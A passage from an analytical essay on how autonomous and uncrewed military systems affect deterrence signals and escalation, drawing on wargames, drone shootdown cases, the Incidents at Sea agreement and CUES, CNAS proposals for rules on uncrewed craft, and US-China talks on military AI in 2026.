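Quek tested how people respond to the four types of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about a country that threatened war unless a rival left a disputed territory. Each read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more believable than one with a cost of 0, while a threat with a cost of 10 was much more believable. A cost of 2 made a difference only with reducible costs.

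This suggests that a state wastes money on a small gesture unless the gesture also makes it easier for the state to follow through. But Quek told participants the cost as a number. A government watching foreign drones has to guess what a maneuver or a software setting cost their operator, and may easily mistake an expensive gesture for a free one. The experiment also measured what people believed about threats, not whether costlier threats were more often sincere.

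### RAND's war with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which machines sent some of the signals. The game was set in a conflict in East Asia, where China, the United States and America's allies had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published an account of the moves.

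China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from the country's central AI decision system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on that system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set the missile defenses on their ships to fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no action.

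China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of it. After the blockade failed, China used submarines and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was sunk. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Up to this point nobody had died. Japan and the United States then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

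Sending one destroyer to one port could have been a sensible limited warning. If an admiral had ordered it, the Americans might have asked what the admiral wanted. Because a program chose the move, they also had to consider that it might mean nothing.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger than when machines decide and people are exposed. Japan and the United States mostly had the safer arrangement in this game, and China had the riskier one. Yet Japan and the United States caused the first deaths, when they had lost only machines. Their caution had let China choose when to escalate.

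RAND blamed the inadvertent escalation on the speed of the autonomous systems, but the Sasakawa account emphasizes two other causes: the players could not tell what principles the machines were following, and attacking something uncrewed seemed like a small step. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, since slowing the machines down would not have made the one-ship blockade easier to understand. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

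### What delegation does to a signal

An uncrewed vehicle may be a weaker signal of its owner's willingness to fight. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the few American troops in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union even though they could never have stopped its army, because their deaths would have forced the United States to respond. A garrison of robots would not have that effect. RAND's game likewise suggested that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but also that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not make a state look less committed to an ally, perhaps because a large fleet of machines still shows that the state is willing to spend money.

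Schelling's account of Berlin may be wrong. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states do not deploy small contingents intending to tie their own hands, because they want to be able to stay out of a war they would regret. If Reiter is right, soldiers were never as binding a commitment as Schelling supposed, and a state loses less by replacing them with drones.

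A state could try to make up for the missing crew by letting the machines fire without permission, so that no leader can back down at the last moment. Giving up that control would be the purest form of tying hands if a rival could verify it, but a rival normally can't see a software setting, and the operator can secretly switch it back. Players in RAND's wargame did use different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. China's lack of response to the autonomous missile defenses in the game could mean that the defenses deterred it, or that it didn't notice or care.

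Leaders also have good reason not to tie their hands. Fearon thought they should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs. Reiter finds that they usually do the reverse, because being dragged into the wrong war would be much worse for them than making a threat that nobody quite believes. They disagree partly because Fearon drew his advice from a model, while Reiter looked at what governments have done.

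Reiter concludes that the Soviet Perimeter system did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. According to most accounts cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and send them the order by rocket. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

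An observer should be skeptical when a rival claims that its weapons will start a war automatically. A claim that its missile defense is automatic is much more believable, because people may be too slow to stop an incoming missile. But the same need for speed makes automatic defense a weak signal of resolve, since a frightened navy would switch it on too.

An observer may also mistake a machine's restraint for a fault. Suppose an uncrewed boat stops 500 meters from a warship. Operators order such a halt in one approach out of 20 to show that they mean no harm, and uncrewed boats break down at about that distance equally often. The halt has only a 50 percent chance of being deliberate. If crewed boats halt deliberately just as often but break down there in only one approach out of 200, a crewed boat's halt is 91 percent likely to be deliberate. The operator of an uncrewed boat therefore gets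 less credit for the same restraint. The operator could show intent more clearly by having the boat back away and hold a steady distance, which a boat with a dead engine can't do.

Signals can be misread when a rival's software is the first to interpret them. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to reduce tension. Players in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a pair of exercises run in early 2023, wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors toward a nuclear-armed rival, but feared that its warning software might not distinguish a show of resolve from preparation for an attack.

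In crisis exercises, CSIS randomly assigned 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, to two groups and told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, although the group without the information talked more about the need to reach the rival through diplomats. With so few players, the exercises could have detected only a large difference, so they do not show that uncertainty about a rival's AI is harmless.

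CSIS is not very worried about the warning software. It argues that wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a program trained on past events should treat another flight as routine. That is reasonable, but a program that discounts unusual events would also tend to discount a deliberate warning, and the sender would think that its rival had understood the warning and chosen to ignore it.

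### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The best evidence on how officials respond to an attack on a drone comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Lin-Greenberg ran nearly identical games that differed in the type of aircraft shot down. The 28 players, all with military experience, worked in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior American commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told that they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a small piloted aircraft and its crew of four.

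All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams had been going to strike anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that those three were exactly the ones in the crewed games. That is suggestive for such a small study, and the players' conversations support it. In the drone games, one player said "We are not going to war over a Predator" and another joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an army colonel in the crewed games announced that "the gloves are off".

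The teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They proposed protests at the United Nations, threats of sanctions, another reconnaissance flight to show resolve, and a display of air power near the border. They wanted to discourage further attacks, but most thought an airstrike would lead to a worse conflict.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. They preferred milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the difference does not depend entirely on someone dying.

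These results fit what Russia did in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. A month later, Turkey shot down a piloted Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect, because a second shootdown in two months might have provoked a stronger response even if the aircraft had been another drone.

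A government can also stay silent about a missing drone more easily than about dead or captured aviators, who create public pressure to act. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilized a massive force.

But Lin-Greenberg's participants were Americans with military backgrounds, not presidents who have to face voters. The Predator was also cheap and aging, and one player thought Katunia was helping the United States retire it. Participants could have responded differently if the drone had been more valuable.

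### The Global Hawk

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had pulled the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could easily have led to a wider war, but did not because the Global Hawk was a drone.

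Trump gave much the same reason. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". Lin-Greenberg writes that Trump reportedly thought retaliation that risked a major escalation would be disproportionate to the loss of a machine. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

The June 2019 case is useful evidence because a president, rather than a planning team in a game, made the same distinction between people and equipment. The drone's price did not seem to matter much. But a leader who wanted to avoid war for other reasons would also find it convenient to say that nobody was aboard, and we cannot know whether the president would have responded differently if a pilot had been in the aircraft.

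The American response was also a signal, but a hard one to read. Iran could have concluded that the United States valued human life and would have responded much more forcefully if someone had died. Or it could have concluded that American drones were acceptable targets. A cyberattack does little to rule out the second interpretation, especially for other governments that cannot see what it damaged.

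### Blame for a machine's mistake

The loss of a drone draws a mild reaction, but in research that Just Security cites, experts forgave harm caused by an autonomous weapon less readily than human error. There is less evidence on reactions to such harm than on reactions to drone losses. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) noted that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions.

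If both findings hold, involving a machine reduces tension when the machine is attacked and increases it when the machine is the attacker. The mildest incident would be a person shooting down an empty drone, and the worst would be an autonomous air-defense battery shooting down an aircraft with people in it. RAND reached a similar ranking in a different way, and it also thought the danger was greatest when machines make the decisions and people are exposed.

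Punishing a rival for delegating a lethal decision makes some sense. Even though nobody chose this accident, somebody chose to let the software fire, and a harsh response gives other governments a reason to be more careful. But it also gives them a reason to lie, because if observers forgive a tired officer's mistake more readily than a software fault, a government whose software has just killed people will want to blame an officer. Observers are unlikely to have access to the records that would show who, or what, decided to fire. Punishing autonomy could therefore make it harder to find out when a weapon was acting autonomously, which engineers on both sides would need to know to prevent another accident.

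### Calmer crises or more probing

Lin-Greenberg's findings support the view that uncrewed systems calm crises. In a later book, he argues that these systems "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A state that wants to object to surveillance can destroy a drone instead of killing a pilot, and the other side can object in turn without starting a war.

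The opposing view is that states will shoot down drones more often because they expect less retaliation. Suppose a state gains 2 by shooting down a rival's aircraft and loses 10 if the rival retaliates. If the chance of retaliation for a piloted aircraft is 60 percent, the expected loss is 6 and the state holds its fire. If the chance for a drone is 10 percent, the expected loss is 1 and the state shoots. Lin-Greenberg accepts this point and reports that leaders in another of his wargames became more willing to shoot down drones when they expected no retaliation, but he argues that the muted responses still keep escalation under control.

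Whether replacing piloted aircraft with drones makes a wider conflict less likely depends on how often a rival shoots them down and how likely each shootdown is to escalate. Suppose a rival shoots down one piloted aircraft every ten years, with a 20 percent chance that it leads to a wider conflict. If the chance is only 2 percent for a drone, using drones instead lowers the risk as long as the rival shoots down fewer than about ten in the same period. Lin-Greenberg's studies provide good evidence that each drone incident is less dangerous, but much less evidence about how many more incidents there will be. They make the view that drones have a calming effect more plausible for an isolated shootdown, but leave it uncertain for a long rivalry.

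The risk may also grow with each incident. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones to spare. A rival that has destroyed nine drones without consequences will probably expect none for the tenth, and may not know it has reached the other side's limit. RAND's game went roughly this way, with machines lost at sea and in the air until Japan and the United States suddenly sank a crewed submarine. Iran could not safely rely on the restraint of 2019 either, since American forces attacked two of its boats over a surface drone in 2026.

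A state can try to prevent this misunderstanding by announcing its limit in advance, but a threat to fight over a drone is hard to believe when everyone knows the drone is expendable. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams threatened military retaliation for any further attacks and planned to escort the next drones with piloted fighter jets. The escorts would have made the threat more credible by again risking American lives, which the drones were meant to avoid.

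## Agreed rules and notification between militaries

A state can announce on its own how close others may come to its ships and drones, but its rivals have reason to doubt the announcement. Two militaries can also agree on such limits in advance. An agreed rule makes behavior easier to interpret because it changes what operators who mean no harm do.

Suppose there is no rule about how close a boat may come to a warship. Of 1,000 boats that a navy meets in a year, 20 are hostile, and 12 of those come within 500 meters. Of the 980 harmless boats, 294 also come that close because they are following a survey line or taking a shortcut. A boat inside 500 meters therefore has a 4 percent chance of being hostile. A captain who fires only when an attack is more than 20 percent likely will not fire on any of these boats, including the 12 hostile ones.

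Now suppose that the navies agree to keep their boats 500 meters away from one another's warships. The attackers carry on as before, but only 29 harmless boats still come closer, because of faults and mistakes. A boat inside the limit now has a 29 percent chance of being hostile. The agreement has removed most of the innocent explanations for coming that close, although the captain has no better radar and knows nothing more about anyone's software.

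The rule lowers the total harm, but all the harm that remains falls on operators whose boats break the rule by accident. As with the drones at the naval base, destroying a harmless boat counts as a harm of 1 and a successful attack as 4. Without the rule, 12 attacks get through, for a total harm of 48. With it, the captain fires at all 41 boats that come too close, which stops the attacks but destroys 29 harmless boats, for a total of 29. The operators of those boats would want a way to tell the captain that a boat has broken down.

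### Signals that sailors already share

Sailors already have agreed signals for showing what a vessel is doing. Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), a vessel that can't maneuver shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and others keep clear of it. One short whistle blast means a vessel is turning right, and two mean it is turning left. A crew that cannot understand another vessel's intentions gives at least five short blasts.

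The regulations also require a powered vessel to give way to another crossing from its right, and the other vessel to hold its course and speed. If the gray boat is coming from the warship's left, it should slow down or turn away. If it does neither in time, the captain knows that it is not following the regulations. A jammed rudder or an attack would explain this, but an ordinary survey by a boat in working order would not.

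### The Incidents at Sea agreement

Collision rules assume that both crews want to avoid each other, but in the 1960s American and Soviet crews often didn't. They bumped each other's ships on purpose, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how, in May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) in 1972.

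The agreement bans mock attacks, launching objects toward the other side's ships and shining lights at their bridges. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, each side also gives notice of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, reports incidents through its naval attachés and meets the other once a year to review them.

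The ban on mock attacks probably matters most for judging intent. A bomber practicing an attack can fly the same path as one carrying it out until the moment a weapon is released. While practice runs on each other's ships were common, a crew that saw a bomber coming in low could assume it was another practice run, but it had less reason to assume this after 1972.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. Relations between the two governments were also improving, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the agreement. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 was a better test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, without any serious incidents between them.

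The annual meetings kept the rules working when relations were bad. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) gives an example from April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The USS Harlan County was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days, then two more incidents. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could call this a breach of the agreement, and that the meeting existed to deal with violations. Two weeks later, the American delegation complained about the Harlan County incidents in Moscow.

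Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. An observer at sea can't establish whether the other government has chosen a practice, but a complaint can test this. If the practice continues after that government has heard about it, the government has probably chosen it. The test might work even better for autonomous boats, because an operator can correct a whole fleet with one software update, and the other side can see within weeks whether the boats behave differently.

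The agreement succeeded partly because it was vague. Its negotiators settled on general rules of conduct instead of fixed distances, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the agreement. An experienced captain knows roughly what "remain well clear" means, but a programmer has to turn it into a number. If two navies choose different numbers, an approach that is normal for one looks like a violation to the other. Publishing a number would solve that, but a rival could then stay just outside that distance indefinitely.

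### Chinese and American ships

China and the United States share a set of rules called the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Zhou (2014), a fellow of China's Academy of Military Science, writes that 21 Pacific states voted unanimously for the code on April 22, 2014, 20 years after New Zealand first proposed it. Under the code, naval crews should keep a safe speed and distance and should not aim guns, missiles or fire-control radars at ships they meet. It also lists English phrases and assigns meanings to green, yellow and red flares, so that crews without a common language can explain themselves.

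CUES isn't legally binding. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes one official on its limits: "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble". The two countries also signed a memorandum on encounters at sea in 2014 and a supplement for aircraft in 2015. Marine Link described the agreements between them as mostly non-binding and sometimes open to different interpretations by the two sides.

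The evidence that these rules changed behavior is weaker than for the 1972 agreement, and some ships have clearly violated them. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites Chinese warships that came dangerously close to American ones in the South China Sea in 2018 and in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. But the American crews knew the approaches were deliberate. INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, thinks that Chinese harassment is meant to make American surveillance off China's coast more costly and risky. A clear violation serves that purpose because the other side can't mistake it for poor seamanship.

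Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the US Navy, argued in 2012 against an INCSEA agreement with China, partly because it would bind only the two navies. Most of the harassment of US ships came from other Chinese agencies and from civilians. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to brake. A government can therefore get around a naval agreement, without admitting it, by using boats that the agreement doesn't cover.

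### Rules written for crews

The same gap exists for uncrewed boats, mostly because of old definitions. The law of the sea defines a warship as a ship with a naval officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The 2014 memorandum borrows that definition, so it appears to leave out uncrewed warships, as War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine officer who wrote the article, also led CNAS's study.

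Other clauses in the memorandum protect crews, which uncrewed boats don't have. It tells commanders not to shine lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but gives no guidance on blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras or jamming its control link. An uncrewed boat may also lack the radio equipment for the usual channels, in which case observers can't infer anything from its silence.

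The collision rules are clearer but leave some questions open. A second U.S. Naval Institute article argues that they cover uncrewed vessels, because a vessel is anything that can be used for transport on water. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that lawyers still dispute whether such craft are vessels. The Naval Institute article also argues that an operator watching through a camera isn't the "proper lookout" the rules require, since sailors have always taken this to mean someone on board. On that reading, every boat with nobody aboard constantly breaks the rules, so this violation is not evidence of intent.

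### Proposals for uncrewed systems

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explained why machines might need their own rules. A human crew can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A program follows its instructions even when they no longer make sense, and its commanders can't anticipate every situation it will face. Horowitz and Scharre suggested an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

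In 1972 the two navies had to persuade thousands of officers to stop daring each other to give way. For autonomous systems, the rules in such an agreement would have to be written into the software months before an encounter. The software would then apply them at any hour, without the lapses of a bored pilot, but a bug could still cause it to break them.

CNAS worked this out in more detail in 2024. It recommended three steps, each building on the one before:

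1. The United States declares that its uncrewed systems will follow rules of this kind, together with allies that have signed CUES.
2. Washington and Beijing make small amendments to their existing agreements.
3. They negotiate a fuller set of rules.

The full set of rules would give uncrewed craft working radio frequencies on which crews could contact them. Each side would avoid blinding the other's navigation sensors or disrupting its control links, and would carry no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except the one on nuclear weapons. Shugart also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue", and wants uncrewed craft to be unarmed in certain types of area. He doubts the two countries would agree on permanent locations for these areas, but thinks they could announce them when tensions rise.

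The notice of lost control deserves more attention than it gets. In the example of the 41 boats, 29 harmless ones broke the rule by accident. If 19 of them had announced the fault, the chance that a boat coming close without notice was hostile would have been 55 percent instead of 29 percent. The 19 would also have been more likely to survive, because the captain could have steered away from them. A notice that gave the cause would be better still, since operators need different help with a broken rudder than with a hijacked control link or a mistaken order.

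An attacker can send the same notice, so the captain shouldn't let a boat come alongside just because its operator says nobody is steering it. A boat that is really out of control can do damage too. A sensible rule would treat the notice as permission to stop the boat by force. This would deprive an attacker of its weapon, and an honest operator would lose only a boat that it had probably lost anyway.

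### An exercise set in 2030

CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an account of the exercise by someone who attended on behalf of one of the funders. The participants were current and former American officials and officers, foreign diplomats, academics, and AI experts, some from leading laboratories. They first discussed a draft of the proposals. Jacquelyn Schneider of Hoover then ran a scenario set in 2030, in which China holds live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides have sent large numbers of uncrewed craft, and war looks close.

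The organizers divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would develop under a different set of measures put in place beforehand by the two countries. Comparing the groups let the experts look for a difference that the rules would make.

The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then ignored them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The other main result, Shugart writes, was that the rules may do little in a full-blown crisis, partly because both sides could then find uncrewed craft useful for the kind of bloodless confrontation the rules discourage.

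This is useful as expert opinion, but it's weak evidence about what two governments would do. The groups differed in their members as well as their rules, and everyone had just spent hours on a paper arguing for the measures. I put more weight on the discouraging result, because it went against the project's purpose.

Shugart gives three reasons for the United States to go first. It would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway, so it gives up little. A public declaration would frame the debate and put pressure on Beijing. And American machines would at least not add to the confusion, which should mean fewer accidents even if other countries' craft behave recklessly.

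The third reason holds up well, but a unilateral rule only protects the United States from being misread and does not help it read anyone else. If only American boats keep their distance, a Chinese captain learns something when one of them comes close. Chinese boats still come close for all the old reasons, so an American captain learns nothing new when they do. Shugart acknowledges another risk, that China could become more suspicious because the United States had moved first.

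### What an outsider can check

CNAS thinks that rules between distrustful rivals should cover only what each side can verify, because otherwise states will suspect violations even when there are none. It divides the facts about an uncrewed craft as follows.

| An outsider can probably verify | An outsider probably can't verify |
|---|---|
| Where an observed craft is and how it moves | How many craft a state has sent to an area |
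| Its everyday conduct toward other craft | What it will do if attacked or crowded |
| Its lights and markings | Whether a person or a program is steering |
| What it broadcasts, by comparing that with other sensors | Which state owns it, or whether a company runs it for a state |
| Weapons that are visible, on some craft | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| | How its owner would react to losing it |

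The left-hand column deals almost entirely with the outside of the craft as it is now, while the right-hand column includes most of what the captain in the strait wanted to know.

A rival could check compliance with these proposals only in part. It can hear whether a boat answers on the agreed frequency and compare the boat's reported position with radar, but it can't tell whether the boat is doing what it reports. Unarmed areas would work for boats with guns on deck, less well for boats with explosives in the hull, and badly for small craft that nobody spots. An operator whose sensors go blind will know that something happened but may struggle to prove who did it.

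The ban on nuclear weapons fails CNAS's own test because outsiders can't verify it. One expert told CNAS that it might also conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which vessels carry nuclear weapons. The ban may still be worth having. Neither country has an obvious need to put a nuclear weapon on a boat that somebody could tow away, so the ban would require little change from either. But an observer shouldn't treat it as evidence that any particular boat carries no nuclear weapon.

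Ownership is a bigger difficulty than its place in the list suggests. Countries sell the same models to several buyers, and companies such as Saildrone run boats under contract for the US Navy. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Laurel Baker (2025) expects such dual-use vessels to become smaller, cheaper and stealthier, and warns that using them in the gray zone between peace and war could add to unpredictable escalation. These boats can be harder to trace than Pedrozo's cargo ships, which had crews, a flag and a home port. If nobody knows whose boat broke the rule, the violation can't be raised with the responsible government at the annual meeting.

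### Promises about software

Suppose a navy promises that its armed boats will fire only when a person gives the order. From the outside, a boat that keeps this promise looks the same as one that doesn't. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and engineers, warned in a working paper (ICRAC, 2018) that a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks its own targets but waits for a human to approve the attack might need only a software switch to become fully autonomous.

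A light or marking on autonomous craft, an idea raised in CNAS's study, would not reliably show which craft are autonomous, because observers could not tell whether it was accurate. It could also quickly become outdated. Founders Pledge expects many remotely piloted craft to have autonomous modes that take over when someone jams the link, so a light that correctly showed a craft was under remote control could become wrong once jamming starts.

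Watching a boat for longer gives only limited evidence that it will keep a promise not to fire first. If it fired first in 1 percent of its encounters, there would be only a 5 percent chance of watching 300 encounters without seeing it happen. A record of 300 quiet encounters is therefore good evidence about ordinary encounters, but it is weaker evidence about the rare tense ones, where the promise matters. Observers also have to start counting again after each update.

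ICRAC's paper points to a complete ban on armed vehicles without crews as a rule that inspectors could check easily. Most of these vehicles have no room for people, so an inspector could pick them out at a base. CNAS considers such a ban unrealistic because militaries already use these weapons widely and have seen them work in combat. Governments might accept a narrower promise, but nobody could verify it.

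A promise about what the craft will do works better than one about its program. "Our boats will stay 500 meters from your warships" applies whether a human operator, a neural network or a faulty autopilot is steering, and any ship with radar can check it. "Our boats won't shoot first", an example that the CNAS workshop considered, also describes behavior, but observers could find it false only after a boat had fired.

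Records could help after an incident. A boat could log the commands it received, and its operator could publish a short mathematical fingerprint of each day's log without revealing the contents. If the boat later hit something, the operator would hand over the log, and the other side could check it against the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since the fingerprint was published, but not that the log was originally accurate or complete. The method therefore protects better against a false account invented afterwards than against a deception planned in advance.

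### Harassment, cover and crises

On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone crashed. INCSEA covers only crewed aircraft, and Shugart notes that the maneuvers would have violated it if the MQ-9 had had a crew.

CNAS doubts that a wider definition would have saved the drone, and so do I. The Russian pilots knew how to behave near an American aircraft, since their government had promised to avoid this kind of flying around crewed ones. A rule covering drones might have helped with the aftermath. Dumping fuel on a drone would have been a plain violation, and the Americans could have raised it at an annual meeting, with video from the drone's camera. They would also have learned more about Russian policy from a repeat than they did from the first case. The benefit is modest and depends on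 both governments still being willing to hold the meeting.

Rules can also help an attacker hide its intentions. An attacker can respect the 500-meter limit until the last moment, and a captain who has relaxed because the boat is following the rules is worse off than one who stayed worried. The shorter the limit, the less time the captain has to respond, and a boat doing 40 knots covers 500 meters in 24 seconds. Navies could choose a longer limit to give crews more time, but vessels could not keep a limit of several kilometers in a narrow strait.

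Even machines that follow the rules can be exploited. If an uncrewed boat always gives way when the collision rules require it, a few fishing boats approaching from the correct side could herd it off its survey line. CNAS mentions a related tactic, in which a rival provokes an uncrewed craft just to observe its programmed reaction. Publishing the rules reveals some of the same information, but it also gives the rival less reason to provoke the craft.

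The hardest objection to answer is that states will drop the rules when they need them most. CNAS's draft lets either side suspend them for as long as it wants. States might not sign without that option, and an announced suspension is at least a warning. But a navy expecting an attack would suspend the rules as readily as one planning it. Once the rules are suspended, a close approach is ordinary behavior again, and the captain's estimate returns to 4 percent.

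States can also break rules in a crisis without abandoning them entirely. India and China had agreed to limit forces along their disputed border, but the agreements didn't prevent deadly clashes from 2020 on. CNAS points out that the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, apparently because of the agreements. Both sides have since violated them regularly, and some Indians now consider them nearly meaningless. CNAS adds that a state may treat the other side's violation as a justification for escalating. A bug in an uncrewed boat could cause such a violation without anyone intending it.

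### Chinese reservations

China has long been skeptical of verification. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think inspections favor the stronger side, and some believe the United States misused arms control to pry open Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. China prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

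These are reasonable worries for a state that thinks it has more weaknesses to hide. They apply much less to rules about distance, lights and radio calls, because each side checks those with its own sensors from its own ships, without letting inspectors aboard. China has also accepted rules like this in a multilateral setting before, when it voted for CUES in its port of Qingdao. In *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from China's National Defense University, Zhao (2014) praised the code as a way to develop cooperation and transparency.

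Another objection is that a rule that makes close encounters safe mainly benefits the United States, because American ships and aircraft patrol off China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol off California. Shugart writes that Beijing tries to discourage these patrols by deliberately making them look risky. If he's right, a rule that reduces the risk would take away a deterrent that China values. The best reply is that China now has large numbers of uncrewed craft of its own and doesn't want a war over one that malfunctions. Its military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes not starting a war by accident.

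### Talks at the end of 2026

International talks on military AI have mostly produced principles. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. At a February 2026 summit in Spain, part of the REAIM series on the same subject, 35 of the 85 countries attending backed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not.

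The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. A separate group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. It works by consensus, and in 2024 Breaking Defense called it "long-stalled". Since 2022, UNIDIR, the UN institute that published Puscas's study, has examined which confidence-building measures could suit AI. Most of this diplomacy concerns human responsibility for the use of force, which is important but does not give a warship's captain any signs by which to judge an autonomous system's intentions.

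The rules for merchant ships are closer to what an observer needs, but they have been delayed. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028. By 2025, it had postponed the guidance to 2026 and the binding rules to 2032. The new code is for cargo ships, so navies would have to decide whether their uncrewed boats should behave like those ships.

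China and the United States have talked more since 2024, when CNAS complained that their militaries were barely using their communication links. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing it, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Such a warning would resemble a notice of lost control, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

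On November 20, Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement goes further than the one the two countries reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A rival also can't observe whether a human made a decision, so the agreement gives a captain facing a Chinese or American boat no new evidence about whether a person is steering it.

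Meanwhile, the two militaries were discussing things they can observe. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). From November 18 to 20, officers in Shanghai reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks*, 2026). The published summary doesn't mention uncrewed craft. To include them, the officers could start by changing the definition of a military vessel. Each side could then check the other's conduct with the radars it already has.

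## Identifying AI agents and checking their purpose

A navy can use its own radar to check whether a rival's boats keep their distance, but a company has no comparable tool for checking on a program that visits its website. Suppose an AI agent starts reading the price and stock level of every medicine on an online pharmacy's website. It might be shopping for a patient, collecting prices for a competitor or looking for a way into the pharmacy's systems. The pharmacy would want to know whose agent it is, what its user told it to do, what it has permission to do, and whom to call if something goes wrong.

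### Registration numbers for agents

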